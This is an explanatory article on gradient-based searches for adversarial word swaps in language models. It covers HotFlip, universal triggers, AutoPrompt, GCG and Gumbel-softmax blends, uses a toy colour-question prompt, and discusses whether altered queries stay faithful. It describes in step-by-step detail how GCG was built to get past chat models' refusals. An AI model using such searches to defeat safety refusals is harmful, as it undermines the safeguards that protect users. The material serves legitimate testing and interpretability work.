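# Gradient search for adversarial word changes: why it drifts from the task, and how limiting the choice of words helps

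## Words as numbers, and what counts as a proper query

Gradient-guided word search finds inputs that push a language model toward an output chosen in advance. Testers use it to look for failures before users encounter them, and interpretability researchers use it to learn what text activates a particular component. The idea came from image recognition, where work in 2013 and 2014 showed that tiny computed changes to the pixels could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Text has turned out to be harder, partly because a model computes with continuous numbers but words are discrete. Changing a word can also change the question, so a surprising answer may be the correct answer to a different question.

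A harmless prompt might read, "The box holds a red pen, a blue cup and a green key. What colour is the cup?" The right answer is "blue", but a tester may want to know which changes of wording would get a model to answer "red". In that case, "red" is the target output, the answer or token toward which the search pushes the model.

A few papers have studied prompts of this kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models keep track of which property belongs to which object, opening with the example of a green square and a blue circle. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the text puts item P in a cyan object and item I in a yellow one, then asks which item the cone contains. Such prompts suit testing because the right answer follows from the material given to the model,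 which avoids disputes about facts.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens instead of letters. Software first cuts the text into these units, which all come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, with tens of thousands of entries or more. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* that "beehive" may be a single token for one model and the pair "bee" and "hive" for another. Swapping a one-token word for a two-token word shifts everything after it by one position. Feng and Steinhardt used only single-token names and countries in their main task, and common colour names are usually single tokens too.

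A token can be written as a one-hot vector or an embedding. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. If the vocabulary were red, blue, green, cup and pen, "blue" would be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). One-hot vectors hold no information about meaning, so "blue" is as far from "green" as it is from "cup". An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training sets these numbers, and *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes them as capturing the token's semantics. Tokens with related uses tend to have embeddings near each other.

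Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by a table of all the embeddings gives that token's embedding. If E is the table, with one row per token, and x is the one-hot vector, then the embedding is e = xE, because the zeros in x remove every row except the chosen one. In everyday use, the software skips the arithmetic and looks up the row. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that the lookup is written as a multiplication because a gradient search needs a slope to follow, and a lookup has none.

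The embeddings then pass through the model's layers, which mix information between positions. At the end the model produces one number z(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. For the box prompt, the distribution might give 0.90 to "blue" and 0.04 to "red" (invented figures). Feng and Steinhardt scored their models by taking the log probability of every token in the vocabulary and checking how the correct one ranked against the other candidates. A search for "red" can use the logarithm of p("red") as its score. Raising that probability from 0.04 to 0.30 would improve the score substantially, but the model would still most likely answer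 "blue".

### What a gradient offers, and where it stops

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the score changes as one input number changes and the others stay fixed. For an embedding with d numbers, it has d entries, ∂s/∂e₁ to ∂s/∂e_d, where s is the score. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the model's weights, while a search keeps the weights fixed and computes slopes for the input. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every position in the prompt.

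The calculation requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and so to its gradients. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with black-box access, where an outsider can only send inputs and see the outputs. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose weights are public, but for the leading commercial models only the company has it.

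An attack on an image can follow the gradient almost directly. The best-known early method, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. The result is still an image because any brightness within the permitted range is valid.

With words, a small step along the gradient usually lands on a point that isn't any word's embedding. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with "blue" at (0.2, 0.9) and "red" at (0.8, 0.3), and the gradient at "blue" points in the direction (0.6, −0.8). A step of length 0.1 leads to (0.26, 0.82), which matches neither word. This point is 0.1 away from "blue" and about 0.75 away from "red", so rounding to the nearest word gives back "blue" and the step changes nothing. A longer step would get closer to "red", but the gradient describes the slope near the starting point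 and can be quite wrong that far away.

Both problems occur in practice. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) moved embeddings by gradient updates and then mapped each one to the closest real token, but the vast majority of positions returned to their original token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had the opposite problem in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They let the gradient move embeddings freely to excite a chosen neuron in a small network they had trained on picture captions. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When rounded to real words, they excited the neuron less than phrases found by searching a collection of existing text.

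That network is tiny by today's standards, but the problem seems to occur in larger ones too. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same failure in reasoning models. An optimised embedding had a strong effect, but rounding it introduced too large an error for the effect to persist.

Some methods round anyway and try to manage the damage. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) alternates a gradient step with a rounding step, and rounds only when the result is a sentence the search has not visited before, since otherwise the procedure can circle through the same few sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) offers a more hopeful case. There the task is to recover a hidden input token by token. The method keeps the in-between vector purely as a guide, ranks the real tokens by their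 distance to it and tries them in that order, and it tends to reach the right token with far fewer attempts. A gradient evidently does hold information about words, then, even though following it does not lead to one. (That task is a kind one: it has a single right token, and the method can verify it.)

The one-hot form is another way to get this information, because e = xE is differentiable with respect to x. A backward pass can assign a number to every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the swap formula uses those numbers to predict the effect of replacing one word with another. Other methods let a position hold a weighted blend of many words, called a soft word, and choose a real word later.

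### Adversarial inputs in pictures and in text

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. Zhang and colleagues write the altered input as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ the change. The distance between x and x′ must stay below a small limit ε. In the targeted version, the model's output for x′ must also equal a chosen t, while in the untargeted version it only has to differ from its output for x.

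For images, limiting the size of the change means nobody has to check whether each altered picture still shows the same thing. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) changed no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255, and GPT-5 then described a different scene, one the researchers had picked, in up to 97% of cases. A change that small cannot make a duck look like a piece of rusty metal to a human viewer, so the original description is still correct, and a model that gives a different one is wrong.

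Text offers no such shortcut, because every change is perceptible and replacing a single word can drastically alter a passage's meaning, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) note in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Some one-word changes do leave the meaning largely intact. In one of the paper's examples, a model judges whether a sentence about a runner heading for the finish line follows from another sentence. Changing "runner" to "racer" flipped the model's verdict from "entailment" to "contradiction", though few readers would see a contradiction. Deleting a "not" also changes only one word, but it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

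Readers cannot always see a change to a text. IBM's *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of text alterations, includes look-alike letters from other alphabets and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen but still change the tokens. A search that swaps ordinary words cannot use these.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a changed input exposes a weakness only if the change should not have altered the expected output. For example, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" should change the translation, but a scoring rule based only on the output would count this as a successful attack. They complained that most earlier work had ignored this point.

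### Hitting the target, reading well, keeping the task

A found input therefore needs three separate checks: whether it produces the target output, whether it is fluent, and whether it is faithful. Anyone can do the first check by running the model. An input is fluent if it reads as ordinary language. It is faithful if it is still a proper query for the task under test, meaning that it still poses that task and has a right answer that can be stated.

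A query can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, "box hold red pen, blue cup, green key. what colour cup" is poor English but fully faithful, while "What colour is the pen?" is good English but asks about the wrong object.

Here is what some one-word changes do to the box prompt, if the task is to give the cup's colour:

| Change | Right answer | Faithful? | If the model answers "red" |
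|---|---|---|---|
| "green key" to "yellow key" | blue | yes | an error |
| "green key" to "red key" | blue | yes | an error |
| "blue cup" to "white cup" | white | yes, with a new answer | an error |
| "blue cup" to "red cup" | red | yes, with a new answer | correct |
| "the cup?" to "the pen?" | red | no, it asks something else | correct, but for another question |
| "blue cup" to "broken cup" | none | no | impossible to mark |

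The input in the fourth row passes all three tests but reveals nothing wrong with the model, so a tester also has to check that the target output differs from the right answer. A search that is allowed to change the cup's colour may well find this useless solution first.

The fifth row depends on how the tester framed the task. Feng and Steinhardt ask the model about every object mentioned in the context, so in their set-up the pen question would be as proper as the cup question. Either choice is fine, but the tester has to make it before the search starts, because otherwise almost any result can be called a finding afterwards.

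Cardoso and colleagues, like several groups before them, measure fluency as the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole input. A low value means that a language model assigns the text a high probability. Golan and colleagues altered natural eight-word sentences so that a model rated the new version at least as probable as the original, yet their 100 participants systematically preferred the original. In one comparison, GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second. A current model would presumably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, but a search can still exploit the measure by finding hard-to-read text that the model rates as probable.

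Faithfulness is harder to measure, and published rates depend heavily on what the judge is asked. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an edit passes if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. This is stricter than the test for a proper query, since it would rule out the white cup. A language model was the main judge, with human annotators checking the riskiest edits, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Tran asked a language model a broader question, whether the meaning was the same, and 74% of word-level edits passed. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human judges required both the overall meaning and the key information to survive. They passed 88.3% of prompts with light typos, 63.3% of those with heavy typos, and between 60% and 73.3% of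 those rewritten in the style of second-language English.

The three studies used different edits, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But all the edits were meant to be harmless, and nobody was looking for bad cases. A search that ranks candidates only by how much they favour "red" gives no weight to meaning, so there is no reason to expect it to do as well.

Some faithful inputs cause errors, and finding them does not always require a search. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, split words and similar noise to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst such edit lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3 points for GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, and 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Tran lists cases where doubling a space turned a right answer into a wrong one. So a tester may be able to find an input that makes a model call the blue cup red. Answers to the box prompt can be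 marked without a judge because the right answer is the word in front of "cup", as long as that word is a colour and the question still asks about the cup.

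## Scoring one word swap with the gradient

The box prompt is about 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change exactly one token in the prompt. To find the change that does most to make the model answer "red", a tester could run the model on every version, but that takes about a million runs for one word, and most searches change several. With white-box access, the tester can instead estimate the effect of every swap from a single backward pass.

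### The first-order estimate

Let s be the score, which for this prompt is log p("red"), let e be the embedding of the word at some position, and let g be the gradient there. If the slopes in g stayed the same however far the embedding moved, the effect of switching to another word's embedding e′ would be easy to work out. One would multiply each slope by the change in its number and add up the products:

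s(new) − s(old) ≈ g · (e′ − e)

The dot stands for this multiplying and adding. The formula is the first-order estimate, and it is inexact because a real model's slopes change between the old word and the new one.

Suppose again that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the tester wants to replace "green" in "a green key". "Green" is at (0, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1). With these invented figures, three possible replacements come out as follows:

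| New word | Embedding | Move from "green" | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2 |
| white | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5 |
| pen | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5 |

"Pen" has the best score by a wide margin, although it isn't a colour and the box would now hold "a pen key". The cup is still blue, so this swap happens not to change the answer. But the formula doesn't account for meaning, and at the end of the prompt it could equally favour replacing "the cup" with "the pen", which would change the question.

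The winning estimate is also suspiciously large. Because the score is a logarithm, adding 2 to it multiplies the probability by about 7.4. If p("red") starts at 0.04, the estimates predict 0.30 after the swap to "yellow", 0.18 after "white", and 5.9 after "pen", which is impossible for a probability. "Pen" is the furthest of the three from "green", and a long move in roughly the right direction gets a large estimate even though the slopes are least reliable at that distance. The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking words than for predicting probabilities. Cardoso and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a token's gradient value predicts what happens when that token is actually swapped in.

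The one-hot form gives the same answer with less work. A backward pass to the one-hot vector yields g multiplied by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the results are −1 for "green", 1 for "yellow", 0.5 for "white" and 4 for "pen". Subtracting the old word's −1 from each of the others gives back 2, 1.5 and 5. All candidates at one position share the same old word, so the subtraction doesn't affect their order, and some methods leave it out. It matters when comparing swaps at different positions, because replacing a word that already suits the target gains less.

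Computing all the slopes of a single score takes less than six times as much work as computing the score itself, and typically two to three times as much, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how software computes gradients. This holds for any number of inputs, though the backward pass needs extra memory. Multiplying the gradient by the table of embeddings adds relatively little work. The million estimates for the box prompt therefore take about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model.

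### HotFlip

An early method used only the signs of the gradient. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At each step they picked a word in the review and replaced it with the dictionary word whose embedding differed from it in the directions given by those signs. They changed the network's classification of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing about 9 words in each, out of an average of 71. But signs alone are a crude guide. In the example above, this rule could not distinguish the moves to "white" and "pen", because both have the signs (+, −).

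*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the full first-order estimate. Its main target was a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into world, sports, business or science and technology. The score was the classifier's loss, −log p(correct label), which is high when the classifier is wrong. The paper wrote a flip from character a to character b as a vector with −1 in a's place, 1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the one-hot gradient gives the slope for b minus the slope for a, and the best single flip is the one with the largest difference. The method also treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because it moves every later character in the word by one place.

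One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip combines several with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number b of partly altered texts instead of only the best one. At each step, it computes a gradient for each of the b texts, scores the possible next flips, and keeps the b best sequences of flips. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimates for its flips, each calculated on the text just before that flip.

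HotFlip with a beam of width b takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes to make r flips. Measuring the true loss of every possible flip would take b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For five flips in a 200-character article, with a beam of 10 and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exact method needs 700,000 forward passes.

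HotFlip worked very well on characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto's centenary moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "world" to 95% in "science and technology". With a beam of 10 and up to a tenth of the characters allowed to change, the search made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% on the original articles to 85.7% on the altered ones. The altered articles were therefore mostly faithful to the originals, partly because a flip was not allowed to turn one real word into another.

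Whole words were a different matter. The calculation stays the same, with one-hot vectors over words instead of characters, but Ebrahimi and colleagues expected most swaps to change the meaning. They therefore allowed a swap only under these conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
- Both words must be the same part of speech.
- The old word must not be a stop-word such as "the" or "of", and the new word must not be another form of the old one.

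Only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps met these conditions on a set of film-review sentences, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had judged correctly. In one of them, "good" became "terrific" in a sentence that mocked everything about a film except its title, which changed the classifier's verdict. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such cases posed less of a threat to word-level models. Their conclusion may hold for this classifier, but the 2% figure depends on how strict the conditions are as well as how strong the model is. With the invented embeddings above, "yellow" and "white" each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to "green", so the 0.8 threshold would reject both, as well as "pen", even though either colour leaves the task intact.

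The search procedure also needed changes to work with whole words. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) reports poor results with the original procedure and suggests that its settings may have suited characters, which have far fewer possible substitutes at each position. Results improved substantially when each new candidate from the same parent text had to change a different position.

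*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses the same estimate for the opposite purpose, to find sentences whose meaning has changed while the model's answer has not. These sentences are used to train dialogue systems to recognise requests they cannot handle. The method takes the most important word in a request and looks for replacements with low similarity to it, reversing HotFlip's condition. It draws a word at random from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest estimated effect on the loss, then runs the model to confirm that the answer is unchanged. In one test on English requests, where the system had learned only a quarter of the request types, training on these sentences brought the accuracy measure to about 79, against 70 for the best earlier method. A tester can therefore use the gradient to look for either kind of failure, but has to set the conditions on meaning separately.

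### One set of words for many inputs

HotFlip alters one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a trigger, a short string of words that would push a model toward a chosen answer when placed in front of any input. They therefore needed to know how swapping a word in the trigger would affect the model on average across a batch of inputs.

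The first-order estimate is linear in the gradient, so averaging the gradients over several prompts gives the same score for each word as averaging its separate estimates. Suppose a second prompt also has "green" in the slot, but its gradient there is (−3, −1) instead of (2, −1). For that prompt alone, the estimates are −3 for "yellow", −1 for "white" and −5 for "pen". The average gradient over both prompts is (−0.5, −1), which gives −0.5 for "yellow", 0.25 for "white" and 0 for "pen". "White" now ranks first, though it was last on the first prompt. Because the search can average the gradients first, it needs to go through the vocabulary only once.

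The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and repeats these steps. It places the current trigger in front of each input in a batch and computes the average gradient of the loss, −log p(target output), at each trigger slot. For each slot, it lists the words with the lowest estimated loss, usually 20 to 100. It then works through the slots from left to right, trying the listed words and keeping those with the lowest true loss on the batch. Wallace and colleagues also tried stepping along the gradient and rounding to the nearest word, and found that the first-order estimate reached a solution faster.

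Against a small model for film reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a follow-up, points out that simple checks can detect such ungrammatical strings. But the reviews were unchanged and the added words express no opinion, so a reader would still call the reviews positive. Wallace and colleagues had to ban sentiment words from the trigger to ensure this, because otherwise the search could have added "amazing" to negative reviews.

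Another of their results is harder to interpret. For models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, they searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence. With "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. The right label for a sentence that begins "nobody a man is running" is unclear, and a reader might well take it as a denial. Wallace and colleagues instead attributed the result to "nobody" being the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. They found that adding other such words, including "tv", had nearly the same effect. Since "tv" doesn't express denial, this suggests the model was relying on individual words.

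They also attacked a model that answers questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. To make it answer "new york" to any "where" question, they fixed that phrase inside the trigger and searched for the words around it. The model gave exactly that answer 46.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% when only "new york" was added before the paragraph. The gradient search had evidently found words, including "where", that made the phrase look like an answer.

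Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the method to find out which facts had been learned by BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. A person might test whether BERT has learned which instrument a musician plays with a sentence like "X plays the ___", but a low score could mean either that BERT lacks the fact or that the sentence is poorly worded. AutoPrompt searches for a better wording. It puts five or seven trigger tokens between the subject's name and the blank, and its target output is the correct answer, so here the search helps the model succeed.

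Each step of AutoPrompt works on one slot in the prompt. The search averages the gradient of log p(correct answer) over a batch of known facts and uses it to list the k tokens it estimates would raise that value most. It then tries each token on a second batch and keeps the best. Making the list takes about one forward and one backward pass, and trying the tokens takes k more forward passes. As with universal triggers, each pass covers a whole batch.

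On a benchmark of facts in 41 categories, such as birthplaces and official languages, BERT got 43.3% right with AutoPrompt's prompts. It got 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier automatic method that used one prompt per category. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any answers in the training facts from the trigger, so the search could not raise the score by putting common answers into the prompt. They concluded that BERT contained more facts than earlier tests had shown.

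That conclusion was too simple, because part of AutoPrompt's score came from patterns that the search had absorbed from the training facts, despite the ban on answer words. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked how many of the test facts could be guessed from the training facts alone. A basic classifier with no language model got 24.6%, partly by learning that any organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt on a copy of BERT with scrambled word embeddings, and it still found prompts that produced some correct answers. The goal of replacing handwritten prompts is also somewhat obsolete now, according to *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), because newer models respond well to ordinary language.

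### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by true score

Universal triggers and AutoPrompt both use the gradient to shortlist words, then run the model to choose among them. This makes sense if the gradient estimate can identify promising words but often misses the best one. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), for example, the word ranked first by the gradient was the best swap only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time.

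Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much the extra classifier runs help. They flipped characters in rude comments until a classifier no longer recognised them as rude. Random flipping needed an average of 56 flips per comment. HotFlip needed 13.8 when it kept only the best text at each step, and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Their own variant, HotFlip+, used the gradient to discard unpromising flips, then ran the classifier on many of the rest, and needed 3.2. Each flip took about four times as long as with the beam of 10, but the whole attack took only about three times as long because it needed fewer flips. The gradient therefore provided most of the improvement over random flipping, and checking the true score added a smaller gain.

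The best-known method of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. They built it to get past the refusals of chat models, but the algorithm works for any target output. When the target is several tokens long, the loss is the sum of −log p over those tokens, each predicted from the input and the target tokens before it. In the paper's main comparison, the search could change 20 slots and ran for 500 steps. Each step goes like this:

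1. Run the model on the current input and do one backward pass. For every slot, list the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
2. Draw 512 swaps at random. For each, pick a slot and then a token from that slot's list.
3. Run the model on all 512 altered inputs to get their true losses.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and begin again from the new input.

Suppose the only slot in the box prompt is "green", and its list includes "yellow", "white" and "pen". Running the model might show that these words actually change the score by 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. GCG would then choose "yellow", where HotFlip would have chosen "pen". Using the true score corrects a bad estimate, but GCG would still choose "pen" if it really raised p("red") the most.

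The published algorithm applies the best of the 512 swaps it tests, even if that swap gives a higher loss than leaving the input unchanged, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. It draws those 512 swaps at random from the 5,120 on its lists, so it tests only a tenth of them.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 2. AutoPrompt picks one slot in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all the slots at once. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of test runs to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce exact target strings. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. GCG probably does better because, at any given step, some slots have no replacement that helps, and a method that picks one of them wastes the whole step. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy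 Gradient Descent* describes this problem in searches that pick a random slot each time, since they can return to one that has just failed.

Those targets were harmful strings, but harmless ones work too. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran GCG for 1,000 steps to make the same families of models produce opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and lines from office emails. Vicuna-7B reproduced the target exactly for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email lines. The larger Llama-2 model, with 13 billion weights, did so for 30%, 13% and 13%. Vicuna-7B reproduced 91% of targets of up to ten tokens, but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22. Increasing the number of slots from 20 to 30 raised the smaller Llama-2 model's rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

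These experiments show how much control the search can gain over a model's output when it can change every token of the prompt. They don't show the model making mistakes, because the prompts contain no question with a right answer. A one-word target such as "red" should be much easier to reach than a whole sentence, so the hard part for the box prompt is probably keeping the question intact.

### What each step costs

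The table compares the methods for an input with 20 slots and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the same size as Llama-2's. The beam and shortlist sizes come from the papers.

| Method | Basis for choosing a swap | Model runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every swap | True score | 640,000 forward |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | Estimate | 10 forward, 10 backward |
| Universal triggers, beam of 5, 20 candidates per slot | Estimate, then true score | 1 forward, 1 backward, then up to 100 forward for each slot |
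| AutoPrompt, 100 candidates | Estimate, then true score | 1 forward, 1 backward, then 100 forward |
| GCG, 512 candidates | Estimate, then true score | 1 forward, 1 backward, then 512 forward |

GCG needs the most computation of the gradient methods that handle one input at a time, but its full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 swaps. Trying every possible swap would take more than twice that many forward passes to change a single word. When there are few words to choose from, the gradient isn't needed. If "green" is the only word that can change and the only replacements are a dozen colour names, testing them all takes a dozen forward passes.

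*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reduces the work in another way. Its method, ARCA, goes through the slots one at a time and averages the estimate over several gradients computed in one batch. It also searches for an input and an output at the same time. When the slot belongs to the output, part of the score is the model's own probability for the word in that slot. One forward pass gives this probability exactly for every word in the vocabulary, so ARCA approximates only the rest of the score.

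Recent papers still use this estimate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies HotFlip's formula to a model's written reasoning to find word changes that would make the text less useful for training a copycat model. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) combines a GCG-style shortlist with a beam search to make test sentences harder to translate. The search starts from real text and keeps the 50 best versions at each step, sampling 64 possible changes to each. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a separately trained predictor, which predicts the gradient from the model's internal activity during a forward pass. The prediction can be inexact because the method, like ordinary GCG, chooses each swap by its true loss.

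## Searching over probability distributions of words

HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG always work on real text, replacing one word with another. Another family of methods gives each slot a probability for every word in the vocabulary, adjusts those probabilities in small steps along the gradient, and turns the result into real words later.

### Blending words

A slot with such a table holds a soft word. Its embedding is the average of all the words' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

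e(π) = Σ π(v) e(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

Here π(v) is the probability of token v and e(v) is its embedding. If "green" is at (0, 1) and "pen" is at (2, 0), a soft word that is 75% "green" and 25% "pen" is at (0.5, 0.75). When one word has all the probability, the formula gives that word's ordinary embedding. Nobody can type a soft word, and the model wasn't trained on any. But its layers accept any list of numbers of the right length, so it produces an output and a gradient.

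The probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The search therefore adjusts a free number θ(v) for each word, and converts these numbers into probabilities with the same formula that a model uses for its output, called softmax. The slope of the score s for each θ(v) is:

∂s/∂θ(v) = π(v) × (g · e(v) − m)

In this formula, g is the gradient at the soft word and m is the average of g · e over the table, weighted by probability. A word's θ rises if its g · e is above that average. Suppose a slot starts with four equally likely words and the gradient is (2, −1), as in the earlier example. One step of size 1 then has this effect:

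| Word | g · e | Slope | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | −1 | −0.53 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| yellow | 1 | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| white | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| pen | 4 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

"Pen" gains the most, as it did with the first-order estimate, because both methods rank words by g · e. But this search takes only a step toward "pen", then runs the model on the new blend and computes a new gradient. If "pen" is less promising than the first slope suggested, the search can still move toward another word. A drawback of the factor π(v) is that a word with almost no probability gets almost no slope, however well it would suit the target output.

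### How a good blend becomes a bad word

The search has to end with real words, and a blend can work when none of its ingredients do. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.60 when the slot's embedding is exactly (1, 0.5), and that this falls with the distance d from that point as 0.60 × exp(−2.2d²). Half "green" and half "pen" gives exactly the right point:

| In the slot | Embedding | Distance from (1, 0.5) | p("red") |
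|---|---|---|---|
| half "green", half "pen" | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.60 |
| green | (0, 1) | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| pen | (2, 0) | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| yellow | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| white | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If the search keeps the most probable word, it has to choose between "green" and "pen", and p("red") drops to 0.04 either way. If it takes the word with the nearest embedding, it gets "yellow" or "white", which had zero probability in the table. Those two words do fairly well here only because this invented space is small and crowded. In a real model, the nearest word can be far away, as Poerner and colleagues found with their neuron vectors.

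Even a word very close to the vector can be a poor guide to what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained vectors to make GPT-2 perform a classification task when placed in front of a text, with a penalty for distance from the embeddings of some unrelated text. One set of vectors sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The experiment covered five tasks and 62 unrelated texts. The average relative loss of accuracy from staying near the unrelated text was 2% or less on four of the tasks and 2.3% on the fifth.

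Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many points in the embedding space round to the same word, and that a deep network can respond very differently to points that are close together. On one task, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest, so the problem seems to get worse with larger models. Their experiments used free vectors rather than soft words, but a table of word probabilities also corresponds to a point in the embedding space, so they expect the same difficulty there.

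### Adding noise so that blends behave like words

A search can avoid misleading blends by scoring the words that a table would produce, instead of their average. It could draw a word at random from the table, run the model on it, and repeat. But drawing a word is a jump, so the search has no slope to follow when changing the probabilities.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a smooth substitute. They started from a known trick for drawing a word. Take the logarithm of each word's probability, add a random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the word with the highest total. This picks each word exactly as often as its probability says. Their method, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the last step with a softmax, which gives the highest total most of the weight instead of all of it:

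y(v) = exp((log π(v) + n(v)) / T) / Σ exp((log π(u) + n(u)) / T)

Here n(v) is the random number for word v, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "yellow", "white" and "pen" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers happen to be 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2. "White" then has the highest total, and the temperature determines how far it dominates the blend:

| Temperature | yellow | white | pen |
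|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

At a low temperature, each sample is nearly a single word. The table with half "green" and half "pen" would then produce samples close to "green" about half the time and close to "pen" otherwise. Both do badly, so this table would score worse in the search than one with all its weight on "yellow". At a high temperature, every sample is a thorough blend of words, so the noise gives little protection against tables like this one.

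At a low temperature, the gradient varies a lot from one sample to the next, which makes the search erratic. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it gradually, without letting it reach zero. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, and others later applied it to text.

### GBDA

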